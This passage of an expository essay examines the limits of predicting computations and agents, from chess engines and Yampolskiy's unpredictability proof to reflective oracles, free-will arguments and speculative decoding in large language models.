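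If the conjecture is true, that is a reason to expect, though not proof, that a trained network's surprisingly good performance also has an explanation. The explanation might be no use to people, because advice of polynomial length can be longer than the circuit, and the center doesn't require that humans can understand it. An explanation of why a language model predicts text well would have to include many of the facts it has learned, such as which surname usually follows "Barack". If the conjecture is false, some circuits have a wildly improbable property with no short indication of why, which is a strong kind of explanatory limit. Neyman writes that this might make the center lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, unless the conjecture failed on a technicality.

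### Why a missing reason would be a separate limit

Whether a particular circuit has property P is decidable, and nothing about it is unprovable. You can run the circuit on all $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in n zeros, and the record is a proof. If the conjecture is false, the circuits that refute it would have proofs of this kind but no short reason. (The conjecture itself may be unprovable. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck.)

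Irreducibility is a separate issue because it concerns the work needed to find one result, while the conjecture concerns what holds for all inputs together. A circuit gives its output for any one input in a single pass through its gates. Suppose a circuit always flips the last bit and puts the others through a long computation with no shortcut. You have to run it to find its exact output, but one sentence explains why it has property P: an input that ends in n zeros always gives an output that ends in 1.

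## A stronger chess player: known outcome, unknown moves

A chess program finishes its calculation for any one position, so finding out what it will play requires neither an endless search nor a new axiom. People facing a much stronger program still can't predict its next move, but they can usually predict who will win.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the difficulty of predicting a smarter mind when he tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI safety, quotes Vinge's account in its entry *Vingean uncertainty*. An author who could think up everything a cleverer character would do would be as clever as the character. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*,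 Vinge (1993) applied this to forecasting and wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine a world with superhuman intelligence felt an "opaque wall" across the future.

The second half comes from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of AI safety. He asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better than Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. His best guess for either player's move is whatever looks best to Yudkowsky himself. But he can predict from his belief that Kasparov will win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had started from a different house.

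### What a rating predicts

Chess ratings put numbers on such forecasts. In the system that Arpad Elo devised, players gain points for good results and lose them for bad ones. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. A 400-point rating lead gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An average of 0.91 over 100 games could come from 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Without draws, a player with a 400-point lead wins a ten-game match about 99.9% of the time.

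The formula doesn't take moves into account, so someone who has never learned how a knight moves can look up two players' ratings and forecast the result. The forecast doesn't help predict the next move, which could be any of about 30 legal ones.

*Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, an online essay, puts the rating of Stockfish 8, a leading engine of 2016, at 3378. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, which would give Stockfish an expected score of about 0.95 against him. That figure is rough because engines mostly play engines and people mostly play people, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable. But the essay also reports that by 2016 no human had won a game against a top engine for almost a decade.

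A rating reduces many skills to one number. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025) quotes a character in the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, who explains a rating gap as many small differences in skill, most of them favoring the stronger player, across the positions that two players are likely to reach. The weaker player may be better in some of these positions. The ranking can also change with the conditions. A contributor to the online thread *shortform 2* gives the example of two engines, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish is stronger in normal chess, but strong human players can easily beat it when it gives up its queen. LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela that starts without its queen, beats strong human players most of the time.

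### Deep Blue and its random double

You can be unsure of every move a stronger chess player will make and still be sure of the result, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. At every turn you expect the same moves from both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

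A simplified game shows why both expectations are reasonable. Suppose exactly one of 20 legal moves is good in each position, you can't tell which, and a player must find it 40 times in a row to win. You give every move a probability of 5%. RandomBlue then wins with probability $20^{-40}$, or about $10^{-52}$, while Deep Blue almost always wins because its choice depends on which move is good. Your 5% reflects ignorance about chess rather than doubt about Deep Blue. If you could work out the good move, you would give it nearly 100%, and RandomBlue would play as well as Deep Blue. More calculation would remove your uncertainty, so it is the same kind of uncertainty as that about the unproved statements that logical inductors assign probabilities to.

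If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, so you should expect a worse result than you did before. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad random draw, so you should expect to win sooner.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's observation into an impossibility proof. It concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

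1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, which is a contradiction. Nobody can therefore predict its decisions.

The result depends on what "accurately predict" means. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions. Refuting that requires getting every action right, so the proof at most rules out a perfect predictor, not a person who gets most actions right. Suppose a club player can name 90% of an engine's moves. If the errors are independent, the chance of naming all 40 of its moves in a game is $0.9^{40}$, about 1.5%. A club player who played the predicted moves would depart from the engine's choice about four times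 a game. Four mistakes are enough to lose to a strong opponent, so the club player can predict most of the engine's moves and still be much weaker.

It takes an experiment to find out how many of a stronger player's moves a weaker player can predict. Some are easy, such as the only legal way out of check. Regan (2024) describes a statistical model that does the opposite, using a stronger player's judgement to forecast the moves of a weaker player, who makes mistakes. Strong engines assign a value to each legal move, and the model turns these values into probabilities that a human will choose each move. To test prediction in the other direction, one could ask club players or weak engines to assign probabilities to a strong engine's moves in thousands of positions, and grade the forecasts with the Brier score.

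Someone who can predict a decision may still be unable to make it, because the prediction can come too late. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that only runs faster, from "strong" superhumanity, which would also think better. A person able to follow the thoughts of a mind running a million times faster would still need about 2,700 years to follow one day of them. With a strongly superhuman mind, more time might not help. As a comparison, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of dog life would lead it to any human insight.

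Tools create a further gap in the proof. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* claims only that the designers of a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A reader objected that one could do all of Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. In principle one could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working at one position a minute would need about 68,000 years to do three minutes of its calculation. With a copy of the program and a fast enough computer, the same person could name every move in time to play it, as people do when they cheat by secretly receiving an engine's moves. Together, the cheat and the engine play as well as the engine alone, though the cheat is no better at chess than before.

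So it matters whether a "person" in Yampolskiy's definition may use tools. If not, the proof doesn't cover predictions made with computers. If any tool is allowed, a person could use a copy of the superintelligence to make all the same decisions. No system could then be smarter than every person, so nothing would meet the definition. Access to information causes the same difficulty. A spy who has read a general's orders can predict the general's next moves without being able to plan a campaign.

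The contradiction also disappears in domains that are simple and closed enough for people to know the best strategy, which Arbital treats as an exception. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child who has learned the right replies can draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

Yampolskiy conceded much of this. He wrote that unpredictability doesn't rule out better-than-random statistical prediction, and he cited Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained automata as a practical demonstration that some features of complex systems are predictable. His later survey with Mario Brcic lists the proof as not rigorous, with the query "definition of superhuman?" beside it. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the form of the proof allows imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions, and they ask how much predictability would be enough.

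Nevertheless, Yampolskiy concluded that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion doesn't follow, even if nobody can predict any of an AI's actions. A programmer can prove that a chess engine never makes an illegal move without knowing which legal move it will make. Similarly, the seL4 proof covers programs that nobody can predict. Whether anyone can state and prove a property that amounts to safety is a separate problem.

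He also suggests estimating how much an agent will surprise a forecaster from the difference in intelligence between them. RandomBlue is a counterexample because it plays terribly but surprises you about as often as Deep Blue does, if your probabilities are well calibrated.

### What the forecaster lacks

The question of which move an engine will play in a given position after a search of fixed length is decidable. If the engine is deterministic, a copy with the same settings will always play the same move, but running the copy takes as much computation as running the engine. An engine that uses several processors at once may not be deterministic, because small differences in timing can affect its search.

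The engine's superior skill doesn't make it computationally irreducible either, because there may be a shortcut for predicting a stronger player's moves. A noughts and crosses program could go through all 255,168 possible games before making its first move, and always start in the centre. Anyone who had watched it once could predict that move without searching.

Conversely, a process with no known shortcut can play chess very badly. A chess program could number the legal moves and use cells from the centre column of Rule 30 to choose one. It would lose to almost anyone who knows the rules and tries to win. Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility as closely related to his result, but his proof uses neither.

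Someone who can't predict an engine's next move lacks skill, computing power or access to the program. A stronger engine can supply the skill, because both programs look for the best move and will often choose the same one. When several moves are equally good, though, their choices may differ. A weaker program that needs less computation might also agree with the engine often enough to be useful. Researchers have tried this approach with language models. None of this would make an undecidable family of questions decidable.

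### Forecasting from goals

Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows that Kasparov wants to win and is good enough to do it. If someone had bribed Kasparov to lose, the same skill would make a loss almost certain. Elo's formula doesn't mention goals, but it assumes that both players are trying as hard to win as they did in the games that determined their ratings. (An opponent who learns of a forecast and changes plans because of it is a further complication.)

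Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought the airport example was less remarkable than he made it sound. One pointed out that a pinball follows an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that knowing the chance of each bounce is enough to work out where a pinball will end up, whereas someone's probabilities for Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict his win. RandomBlue shows why this reply is right.

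A thermostat is a better comparison. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat corrects deviations from 20°C whatever their cause, so the forecaster doesn't have to know about each disturbance. The driver responds to a closed road in the same way. Such forecasts therefore require a system that can handle whatever happens, which a thermostat can't do without a heater, but they don't require the system to be very intelligent.

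The rules of chess define what counts as winning, but a forecaster may have to infer another agent's goal from its past actions. Arbital suggests finding a compact description of the results of those actions and predicting similar results in future. But behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal. Brcic and Yampolskiy report a proof that even a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate what an agent wants from how it plans. A chess player who loses every game may be a weak player trying to win or a strong one trying to lose. Both explanations predict another loss under the same conditions, but they predict different results if there is a large prize for winning.

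Some forecasts don't require knowing the goal. Arbital argues that if people found a well-made alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that its purpose involved moving electrical energy efficiently, even if they had no idea what the energy was for. Many different goals require the same means, such as energy and materials, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Spreading would be useful for many goals but not all, since an agent might have the goal of staying where it is. Bostrom also proposed forecasting from the values of the people who build the system, but that again requires knowing the goal.

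Physical laws give firmer limits. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proposed using them to exclude possible futures. Even a much stronger chess player can't make an illegal move, and no agent, however intelligent, can turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. These exclusions are only as reliable as our knowledge of the laws, and they leave many possibilities open.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge on a mailing list whether humans could understand anything about beings far beyond them. Hal Finney argued that even insects have a useful model of humans. A butterfly that flees from every large animal avoids many people who would catch it, without understanding why they want to. People might similarly predict the few aspects of a superior being's behaviour that matter to them. Such predictions can still fail, since fleeing from large animals doesn't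 protect a butterfly from insecticide. Vinge's own claim in the debate was more modest than the image of an opaque wall suggests. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

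## Agents that react to forecasts about themselves

Some agents react to forecasts about themselves. People who forecast a chess game usually assume that the players won't, either because they don't hear the forecast or because they don't care about it. The simplest example of an agent that does react is a box with a red lamp and a green lamp. A forecaster announces which lamp will light by pressing a red or a green button, and the box then lights the other one.

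Suppose a box lights green when a forecaster announces that it will light red, and red when she announces green. Neither announcement can be right, even if she knows exactly how the box works. The proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem has the same form, because it uses a program that gets the checker's verdict about itself and then does the opposite. But that proof requires programs that may run forever, and it rules out only a checker that works for all of them. The box is finite and reacts at once, and a single box is enough to make every forecaster's announcement wrong.

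If the forecaster is about to press red, she already knows that the green lamp will light, but she can't announce this with the buttons. So no question about the box is undecidable, and predicting it takes almost no computation. She can't announce a correct forecast because there is no fixed point, which here means an announcement that is still true after the box has reacted to it.

### Hidden forecasts and mutual simulation

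A forecast can be right if the box never receives it. For example, the forecaster could press the red button and write "green" on a piece of paper that she keeps in her pocket.

An agent can make a forecast wrong even when the forecast is hidden from it, provided it can work the forecast out for itself. Suppose the predictor is a program and the agent has a copy of its code. If the predictor finishes in 1,000 steps and the agent has 100,000 steps before it must act, the agent can run the predictor, read the result and do the opposite.

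If the agent has 1,000 steps and the predictor has 100,000, the predictor can simulate the agent's whole run and report what it does. The predictor is right even if the agent tries to guess the forecast and defy it, because the simulated agent makes the same guess and the same choice.

If the predictor and the agent each begin by simulating the other and neither has a time limit, neither finishes, because the predictor runs the agent, which runs the predictor, and so on. A time limit prevents this endless nesting. Suppose the agent stops simulating after 1,000 steps and lights the red lamp. A predictor with 100,000 steps runs the simulated agent to that point and correctly predicts red. A predictor with only 1,000 steps will probably run out of time before the simulated agent stops, and will have to guess.

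Two opponents can't always predict each other, even if both have unlimited computing power. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices are the same, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code and can predict each other's choice. If the first is going to play heads, the second will play tails, but then the first would have foreseen this and played tails too. All four combinations fail in this way, because the losing player could always have won by switching. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing against them.

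### Public forecasts that come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether publishing a forecast, for example of a price, must make it false. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls. All three concluded that at least one forecast can be published and still come true if people's response varies continuously with it, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result.

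Let f(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate gets if pollsters publish the forecast p. The forecast is right if f(p) = p. Since f(p) is always between 0 and 1, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If f is continuous, f(p) − p must therefore be zero for some p, and that forecast is right. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

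Suppose, for example, that some supporters stay at home when their candidate seems to be winning, and that

$$f(p)=0.6-0.2p.$$

A forecast of 60% leads to a share of 48%, so it defeats itself. A forecast p fulfils itself if p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which gives p = 0.5. A pollster who doesn't know the formula could approach this value by publishing each result as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 60%, the results are 48%, 50.4% and 49.92%, each a fifth as far from 50% as the one before.

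Repeated correction works here only because the response to the forecast is weak. If f(p) were 1.25 − 1.5p for forecasts near 50%, a forecast of 50% would still be correct, but a forecast of 60% would lead to 35%, and a forecast of 35% to 72.5%. Each correction would multiply the error by 1.5. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but finding it may require knowing how people will respond.

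There can also be several correct forecasts. If depositors withdraw their money when they hear that a bank will fail, and leave it there when they hear that the bank is safe, either forecast comes true. The forecaster then can't avoid influencing the outcome.

The box with two lamps has no correct forecast because its response to forecasts is discontinuous. Announcing a probability doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the box lights green if the announced chance of red is at least 50%, and red otherwise. The actual chance of red is then 100% for any forecast below 50% and 0% for any other forecast, so it never equals the announced chance. If the box instead lit red with probability 1 − p when the announced chance of red was p, its response would be continuous and a forecast of 50% would be correct.

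A crowd can smooth out such jumps without any randomness. Suppose each of 1,000 voters backs a candidate only if the forecast of the candidate's share is below that voter's personal threshold. Each voter switches abruptly, but if the thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the total changes by only one vote at a time as the forecast rises. A public forecast of 50% is then right to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

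### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the jump by letting the forecaster randomise. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain type in one step. Their reflective oracle receives a program M and a probability p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M can also consult the oracle. The oracle must always answer yes if M's probability of outputting 1 is above p, and always no if it is below p. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

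Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The program outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is less than 1/2, then 1 − x is more than 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. But then x would be 1.
- If x is more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. But then x would be 0.
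- If x is 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow the oracle to answer at random.

The paradox disappears, but the answers are no more informative than coin tosses. If the program asks about a probability of 0.8 instead, by the same reasoning the oracle must answer yes 20% of the time.

An oracle for the halting problem can answer questions about ordinary programs, but in general not about programs that consult an oracle themselves. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists for all programs that always eventually output 0 or 1, including those that consult it.

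In Matching Pennies, each player can ask the oracle which choice has the better expected result. If either player favoured one side of the coin, the other would always choose the side that exploits this, and the first player's choice would no longer be the best one. The only consistent outcome is that both choose heads half the time, so each player can know the other's odds exactly but not their next move. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents of this type always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it.

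An ordinary program can work out suitable odds for a finite set of questions by using any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria. The programs those questions are about must consult the oracle only on questions in the set, and only a limited number of times. A reflective oracle for all programs is a theoretical device.

### Rational players who can't learn to predict each other

Without an oracle, players have to learn about each other from experience. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that even perfectly rational players can't always do this.

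In their example, two players repeat a version of Matching Pennies forever and see every move. Before the first round, a random draw from a continuous range shifts each payoff slightly. Players know their own payoffs but not their opponent's. In every round, each player forecasts the opponent's move and makes the best choice given that forecast. The argument is easiest to follow if the players care only about the current round and base their forecasts only on earlier moves:

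1. A player has a reason to randomise only if the forecast makes heads and tails exactly equally good. Without the shifts, this happens at a forecast of 50% heads. With them, it happens at some other number close to 50%, which depends on the player's own payoffs.
2. One could list all the possible sequences of earlier moves, and therefore all the forecasts that a player might ever make. The chance that a number drawn from a continuous range exactly equals one on a given list is zero. So both players always strictly prefer one side of the coin, and their payoffs and the earlier moves completely determine what they do.
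3. If the first player gives more than about 50% to the second player's actual move, the first player will match it. If the second player gives more than about 50% to the first player's actual move, the second player will avoid matching it. These can't both happen.

So in every round, at least one player gives a probability of about 50% or less to a move that the opponent is certain to make. Neither a longer history nor a better learning method helps.

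The result depends on the players' uncertainty about each other's payoffs. If they knew these payoffs, both could play the Nash equilibrium probabilities, and neither would have a reason to change. Brcic and Yampolskiy accordingly list the unpredictability of rational agents as a limit on induction (learning from experience), separately from undecidability. The result also depends on a strict standard, under which a forecast of 50% in every round fails because the next move is actually certain, even though that forecast may be the best a player can do.

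Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found in 1993 that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some positive probability to the strategy that the other actually uses. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is difficult to guarantee because each player chooses the best response to a list of strategies that the other might be using. The other player's list must include this response, but adding it can change that player's own best response, which the first player's list must then include.

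Reflective oracles solve this problem too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of all the strategies that a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle. The list includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out and the best responses to beliefs about the list itself. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein had used the same idea in a 2016 paper. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, that paper was the first to solve the grain of truth problem, but it concentrated on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original version.

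Wyeth and colleagues prove that in a known repeated game, players who start with such beliefs come as close as you like to a Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game either, the proof requires them to use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to the probability the player currently gives it, and acts for a while as if it were true.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Wyeth and colleagues assume that the actual game is on a list of possible games, but a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certainly not on any list written beforehand. Wyeth and colleagues' strategies are also hard to use, because a program can calculate better and better approximations to them, but there is no general way to tell how good the current approximation is.

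### Does unpredictability make something an agent?

People often don't know what they will choose until they have chosen it. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that the limits of computation explain both this and the impression of having free will. He uses the term "deciders" for people, animals and machines that make decisions, and treats them as programs that answer yes or no.

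Lloyd adapts two proofs. The first is the halting proof, which implies that no algorithm can predict, for every decider and question, whether the decider will reach a decision and what that decision will be. The second resembles the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. If deciders have a deadline, and failing to answer counts as a no, their decisions become computable, but any general method of predicting them must sometimes take longer than the decider does. Lloyd concludes that deciders can't in general know their own decisions without a process that takes at least as long as deciding.

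Lloyd's theorems apply to methods that have to work for every decider, so they don't show that any particular decision is hard to predict. Lloyd himself describes one that was easy to predict. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he was going to order. Lloyd also claims that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them, but that doesn't follow from a theorem about what must sometimes happen.

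Lloyd also proposes a test for whether something is likely to believe it has free will. It must make decisions, reason in a way a computer could simulate, be able to model itself and other deciders at least partly, and be unable to predict its own decisions. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. He thinks a phone's operating system meets the criteria, though he doesn't claim it is conscious.

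Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, wanted to explain actual freedom, not just the impression of it. Their example is a cook named John, who sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. One night, a machine scans John and his flat in perfect detail, and a computer locked in a safe works out what he will make for breakfast. They argue that what matters is whether the computer's calculation has to include something that corresponds to John's memory of his wife, not whether it finishes before John does. If every successful prediction must include it, the memory is indispensable to the decision, and if the memory is also part of who John is, then John is the source of the decision.

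Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood. Unlike computational irreducibility, which concerns how quickly one can predict a process, sourcehood concerns what a prediction has to contain, however long it takes. They conjecture that a large class of programs have this property, meaning that a universal machine could get the right results on most inputs only by going through copies of the program's successive states.

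They haven't proved the conjecture, and it isn't yet precise. It holds for a standard textbook universal machine, which imitates a program one step at a time. There are some obvious exceptions, such as a program that laboriously calculates a huge prime number and then outputs nothing. A universal machine could recognise this program and skip the calculation. The main difficulty is to define what it means for one machine to contain a copy of another's states. Krumm and Müller first tried requiring that a simple procedure could read the copy off, but found two problems:

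- A clock machine only counts steps. A fairly simple procedure could read the count t and then run any program for t steps itself. By this definition, the clock would contain a copy of every program's run.
- Another universal machine could imitate a program step by step but keep nearly all of the program's data encrypted, with a key that takes an extremely long time to compute. The copy is there, but it seems that no simple procedure could read it.

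They now suggest requiring that similar states of the original correspond to similar states of the copy, but they don't have a general definition of "similar".

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the stronger claim that, for every autonomous system, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable. He defines an autonomous system as one that has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, chooses actions partly on the basis of those states, and can both read and change its environment. His proof constructs such a system, which uses its environment as the tape of a universal Turing machine. This shows that undecidable questions exist for some autonomous systems, but doesn't show that they exist for all.

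A thermostat with a timer appears to be a counterexample. It records how long the heating has been off, uses this to determine when to switch it on, and both measures and changes the room's temperature. Yet if the room has finitely many states and follows a fixed rule, running the system until a state repeats shows whether it will ever reach a given state. Azadi adds the condition that the system can achieve arbitrary goals, which excludes the thermostat but probably also excludes every real agent.

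Azadi's definition of irreducibility also fails. It requires the shortest program that computes a process's output from its input to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program already does this, and its length is fixed, so no process whose running time grows without limit can be irreducible in this sense. The universal machine with a growing delay is a counterexample to his further claim that undecidability leads to irreducibility, because some questions about it are undecidable but it still has a good shortcut.

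Even if these problems were fixed, undecidability wouldn't distinguish agents from other complex processes. Rule 110 is universal, so there are undecidable questions about it, but it has no goals and makes no choices. Computational sourcehood might apply as well to a cellular automaton as to a cook. Krumm and Müller deliberately leave out deliberation and moral responsibility, and present sourcehood as only one aspect of free agency. Reacting to forecasts doesn't distinguish agents either, since the box with two lamps reacts to them using only a couple of switches.

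In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) reports that the philosopher Christian List bases free will on intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control, and explicitly doesn't require unpredictability. On List's view, Lloyd could have chosen his lunch freely even though his wife knew what he would order.

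## Large language models: what has been forecast and how well

Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch order because she had often seen him order, not because she had a theory of how he chose. Most forecasts about large language models also rest on past behaviour. Researchers have tried to predict a model's next words, how often it will do something rare and harmful, and what future models will be able to do. They have checked many of these forecasts against the results, so we can see how large the errors were and where they came from.

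### Guessing the next tokens with a smaller model

Viriyasuthee proved that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, so its next token is decidable, and one pass through the network finds it. It is less obvious whether a much smaller calculation would give the same token. Companies that run language models test this constantly, because they speed the models up with a technique called speculative decoding.

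A model normally writes one token per pass, and each pass needs the tokens before it, so 100 tokens take 100 passes in a row. But given a ready-made continuation, the model can work out in a single pass what it would have written at every position. Speculative decoding makes use of this:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, say three.
2. The large model processes all three in one pass, which gives its own probabilities for each position and for the position after them.
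3. The system keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model would not have chosen. It replaces that token with the large model's choice and discards the rest. If all three were right, it adds a fourth token from the same pass.

The result is what the large model would have written alone, apart from rounding effects. If the large model picks its tokens at random, the system needs a subtler rule for accepting drafts. Suppose the large model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The system accepts every drafted "dog" and three out of four drafted "cats", and writes "dog" whenever it rejects a "cat". "Cat" then appears 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, which matches the large model's probability.

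Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, give the standard estimate of the time this saves. If the system accepts each drafted token with probability α, drafts k tokens at a time, and one pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a large pass, the expected speed-up is

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{(1-\alpha)(1+kc)}.$$

The factor $(1-\alpha^{k+1})/(1-\alpha)$ is the average number of tokens per large pass. With α = 0.8 and k = 3, this is 2.95. The speed-up is then 2.1 if a draft pass takes an eighth as long as a large pass, but only 1.4 if it takes three eighths as long. Liu and colleagues measured or estimated these two ratios for real pairs of models, one with 70 billion and 1 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. On school mathematics problems, the system accepted similar shares of the two draft models' tokens (75% and 81%), but the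 larger pair gained much more speed.

### How much of the computation has a shortcut

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, compared six draft designs on ten sets of tasks, using large models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Where the 8-billion-parameter model usually gave one next token a high probability, each pass produced an average of 5.4 to 6.4 tokens, depending on the type of design. Where its probabilities were more spread out, the average fell to between 3.3 and 3.7. The better designs processed a single request about three times as fast.

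The gap in size can be much larger. *Exstill* (2026) cites a comparison by the chip maker NVIDIA in which a 4-billion-parameter model drafted nine tokens at a time for a 122-billion-parameter model, with an accepted length of more than five. *Exstill* also cites a report that a new drafting method made the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 60 to 85% faster for each user than an earlier method did.

Some text is repetitive enough to predict without a neural network. Liu and colleagues tested a method that, when a phrase recurs, copies what followed it earlier. It usually did worse than a trained draft model, but for two of the large models it did better on code editing, where most of the output repeats the input.

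So a small fraction of the computation is enough to predict much of what a large model writes. But speculative decoding doesn't reduce the total work, because the large model still has to process every token of the final text, plus the drafted tokens that the system discards. Liu and colleagues found that this checking took between 42% and 95% of the running time. The technique saves time only because a chip serving one request spends most of each pass fetching the model's weights from memory, so it can check several tokens in about the time it needs to produce one.

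Speculative decoding helps less on a busy chip, which has less spare capacity. When Zhou and colleagues ran 64 requests at once and checked up to eight tokens per pass, most designs sped up decoding by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. With up to 16 tokens per pass, the advantage almost disappeared, and in some cases speculative decoding was slightly slower than ordinary decoding.

Without the check, the draft model would be a real shortcut, but its errors would accumulate. If it has an independent 80% chance of matching the large model on each token, the chance of matching 100 tokens in a row is about one in five billion. In practice, guesses tend to get worse further ahead. Liu and colleagues cite GLM-4.5-Air, whose built-in draft component had acceptance rates of 92% for the first token, 68% for the second and 38% for the third. An unchecked draft might still express the same idea in different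 words, as a coarse-grained automaton keeps the outline of a pattern, but acceptance rates don't measure this.

Most of the best draft components also don't forecast independently of the large model. All six designs that Zhou and colleagues compared use internal signals from the large model's latest pass, so it must already have run up to that point. Even if a threefold speed-up did reduce the work, it wouldn't contradict computational irreducibility, because Zwirn and Delahaye's definition ignores constant factors. Nobody has a general method for finding a model's 10,000th token without producing the tokens before it, or a proof that no such method exists.

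The forecaster guesses wrong mainly because it uses less computation than the large model. An exact copy of the large model, given the same random draws, would make no wrong guesses, but it would take as much computation as the original. If the forecaster doesn't know the random draws, no amount of computation can eliminate wrong guesses. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) derives limits on the average number of tokens that any deterministic drafting method can get accepted per pass. These limits depend on how random the large model's choices are and how many tokens the hardware can check at once.

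Published speed-ups are also hard to compare. On one set of mathematics problems, the reported speed-ups of the fastest and slowest of four draft designs differed by 4.6. When Zhou and colleagues trained all four on the same data and ran them under the same conditions, the difference was 1.5.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, using the model's probabilities and a setting called temperature. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, but the same prompt can still get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The researchers sent it "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

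All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, and the most common complete answer occurred only 78 times.

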